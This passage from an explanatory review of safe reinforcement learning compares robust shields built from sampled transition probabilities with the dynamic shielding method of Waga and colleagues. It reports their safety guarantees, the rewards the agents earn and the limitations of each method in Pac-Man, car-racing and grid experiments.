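The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields kept the agents within the limit in every task where they could be built. With few samples, the shields were stricter than necessary, and the agents earned less reward. For Pac-Man with unreliable moves, the smallest samples were not enough to build a robust shield. As the samples grew, the agents' rewards approached those earned with a shield that used exact probabilities.

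The shield that treated its estimates as exact often earned high rewards, but with small and medium samples it frequently exceeded the risk limit. If a risk estimate is too low by chance, the agent can take more risk than the limit permits, because the shield leaves no margin for error.

Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, which is enough to reveal a shield that fails often but far too few to confirm a limit of 1%. The evidence that the shield meets that limit comes mainly from the theorem.

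The program also simplified how the budget was divided. The agent chose only its actions, and the program gave every possible next state its minimum β plus the same extra amount, as large as the inequality allowed. This is still safe, but it removes some of the freedom that the optimality theorem relies on. In the two-branch example, both branches would get a budget of 0.5, which would rule out both policy 1 and policy 2.

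The samples came from a simulator, where failures do no harm. On a real machine, trying every action in every state would mean trying the dangerous ones too. The guarantee applies only after the shield is in place.

### Learning the model during training

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that starts with no model and learns one while the agent trains. The program records actions and observations and builds a finite-state machine that reproduces them, merging situations that have led to the same results over a long enough sequence of steps. It then solves an ordinary safety game on this machine and updates the shield, repeating this throughout training.

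Merging lets the shield block some actions before the agent has tried them. If an action led to a crash in one situation, the shield also blocks it in others that seem equivalent. In a car-racing simulation, this reduced the number of training episodes in which the car spun out of control by about 77%. On a grid with another robot, the number of episodes with a collision fell only from about 7,000 to 5,600. After training on that grid, the agent completed 73% of its test episodes safely, compared with 80% for an agent trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield had blocked some useful exploration by mistake.

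The method does not guarantee safety during training. It treats unseen transitions as safe so that the agent can explore, which means the shield blocks nothing at first. The safety theorem applies only once the learned machine is a correct abstraction of the real system. Waga and colleagues argue that the shield eventually blocks all unsafe actions if the agent keeps trying every allowed action and the episodes are long enough, but they give no limit on the number of failures before then. The robust shields, by contrast, count an outcome that never occurred in the samples as possible unless the designer's assumptions rule it out, and the adversary can give it the highest probability that the data allow.
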